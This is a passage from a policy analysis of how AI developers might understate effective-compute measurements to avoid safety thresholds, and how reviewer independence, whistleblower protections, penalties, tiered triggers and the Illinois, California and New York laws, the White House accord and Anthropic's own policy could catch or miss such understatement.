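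Repeating the developer's calculation would not reveal that its baseline was favourable, so the reviewer should also measure the gain against a baseline that the developer doesn't know in advance, and publish both results. The reviewer would need access to training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Few people outside the companies can judge a scaling law, and some of them may hope to work for a developer later. Assigning reviewers at random wouldn't remove that conflict of interest, but a waiting period before they could take such a job would reduce it.

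### Staff reports, penalties and smaller steps

Protecting employees who report understatement helps mainly against falsification. It would help more against selective choice of measurement methods if the developer had filed its method in advance, since an employee could then point to a written rule that the team had broken. The protection costs little, but it can fail if only a handful of people see the calculation, because management could easily guess who reported it.

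Penalties for false statements don't cover every understatement, because a developer can report only a low figure that is true. A regulator could require the developer to list every figure it calculated, so that leaving one out would count as a false statement. Careful teams might respond by never calculating the figures that would show larger gains. Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from publishing more than they have to.

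A developer has less to gain from a small adjustment if its obligations rise in steps. It might publish its calculation and run automated tests at twofold, get an outside review of the measurement at threefold, and do the full assessment at fourfold. Lowering its figure from 4.16 to 3.92 would then let it avoid only the full assessment. The drawbacks are more paperwork and more thresholds at which a small adjustment benefits the developer slightly.

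Assigning full assessments by lottery would remove the sharp cutoff at a fourfold increase. Suppose the chance of a full assessment rose evenly from zero at a twofold increase to 100% at fourfold. Reporting a 3.92-fold increase instead of 4.16-fold would then lower the chance only from 100% to 96%. A model with a threefold increase would have a 50% chance of a full assessment, compared with no chance under a single fourfold trigger.

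### What the state laws reach

None of the American state laws described here requires a developer to measure effective compute, but some could apply to a measurement that a developer has promised to make.

| Law | Timing | Outside review | Does it reach effective compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Yearly; developer chooses and pays | Only if the developer's own framework uses it |
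| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | Only if the framework uses it, with no routine check |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None required | Only if the framework uses it, with no routine check |
| California SB 813 | Rules for approving reviewers due by January 2028 | Voluntary; developer may pay | Possibly, if a reviewer proposes a method |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor registry due by January 2029 | Regulates auditors, doesn't order audits | Only through auditors' independence |

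Illinois comes closest to such a safeguard with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. From 2028, those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it decides whether it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. Each year, an outside auditor with access to unredacted material must report whether the developer has substantially complied.

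Suppose the invented developer wrote its fourfold trigger into such a framework. The auditor could check whether the developer had done the calculation and acted on the result. If the framework specified 60/40 weights, the auditor could also report a switch to equal weights as a clear deviation. But if it mentioned only a weighted mix of datasets, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, the 3.92 result would comply.

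The Illinois law bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, so a lenient firm could win more business, as lenient firms did in Gujarat. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law, and the legislature could use a similar levy to pay auditors.

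Critics of the bill worried instead about the auditors. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as one. Lawmakers then clarified who may do the audits, but a representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This objection is fair for effective compute, because deciding whether a baseline is reasonable takes a lot of judgment. That is another reason to make the developer file its method first.

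The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, or breaks its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to Anthropic if a month's delay would cost it $280 million, as in the earlier illustration. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, rises with a developer's turnover. Illinois also exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect a defensible figure of 3.5.

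Illinois gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who fits scaling laws might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies. Employees who qualify can report anonymously within a large company, which must update them monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

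California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to have safety plans. Before Illinois adopted its law, the law firm Akerman wrote that neither state had a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their plans. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither requires independent audits, and New York has no whistleblower provisions. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In New York, a developer could probably understate a promised measurement for years unless somebody leaked it or the state investigated.

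California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to write rules for approving "independent verification organizations", but explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must describe the metrics and methods they propose to use, and approved organisations must summarise them in a yearly report. An applicant could propose a standard way to measure effective compute, which would give developers less freedom to design their own, but nobody knows yet whether any will. Developers have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because one done to an approved standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

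AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. The legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says auditors can't retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff, and members of the public can report misconduct. An auditor also can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have extended the ban on accepting a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that waiting period, an auditor can still hope for a job at the company afterwards.

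### The White House accord and developers' own rules

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits. It has no formal enforcement mechanism.

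CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to prevent problems such as models accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the published terms covers how a developer measures effective compute, so a company could follow them all and still choose whichever baseline it liked.

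The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also be able to act against a developer that publishes a false figure. Baker Botts reports that the agency is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. Publishing an invented effective-compute figure to reassure customers could conceivably count as deception. A selective figure published with an accurate description of the method would be much harder to challenge, and the FTC would have nothing to examine if the developer published no figure.

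Developers have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Unlike a yearly auditor, these evaluators could watch the team choose its baseline and ask what other results it got. Besides a general right to test models, they would need access to the small training runs and the fitted curves, and permission to publish a disagreement.

Anthropic's current policy goes further on outside review than the accord does. Reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and a reviewing organisation shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI companies. Anthropic chooses the reviewers but needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, so Anthropic no longer has the general veto it had over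 METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report. But confidential information includes a model's size and cost, so a reviewer who disputed an effective-compute figure might not be able to publish the numbers behind it.

The policy also gives staff more ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports. A complaint can go to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about the officer must also be able to reach a board member. These protections are useful because the officer interprets the policy and approves the Risk Reports. They would cover an effective-compute calculation only if Anthropic still relied on one in a report, since the policy no longer requires one.

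A more basic gap is that the outside review is compulsory only if the public version of a Risk Report leaves out important information and the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross that threshold is the doubled rate of progress, which Anthropic measures itself. If Anthropic understates the rate, it might therefore not have to bring in the reviewers most likely to notice. Since version 3.2, released in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review even when no model has crossed the threshold. But the Trust would need a reason to ask, and it gets its regular briefings from Anthropic.
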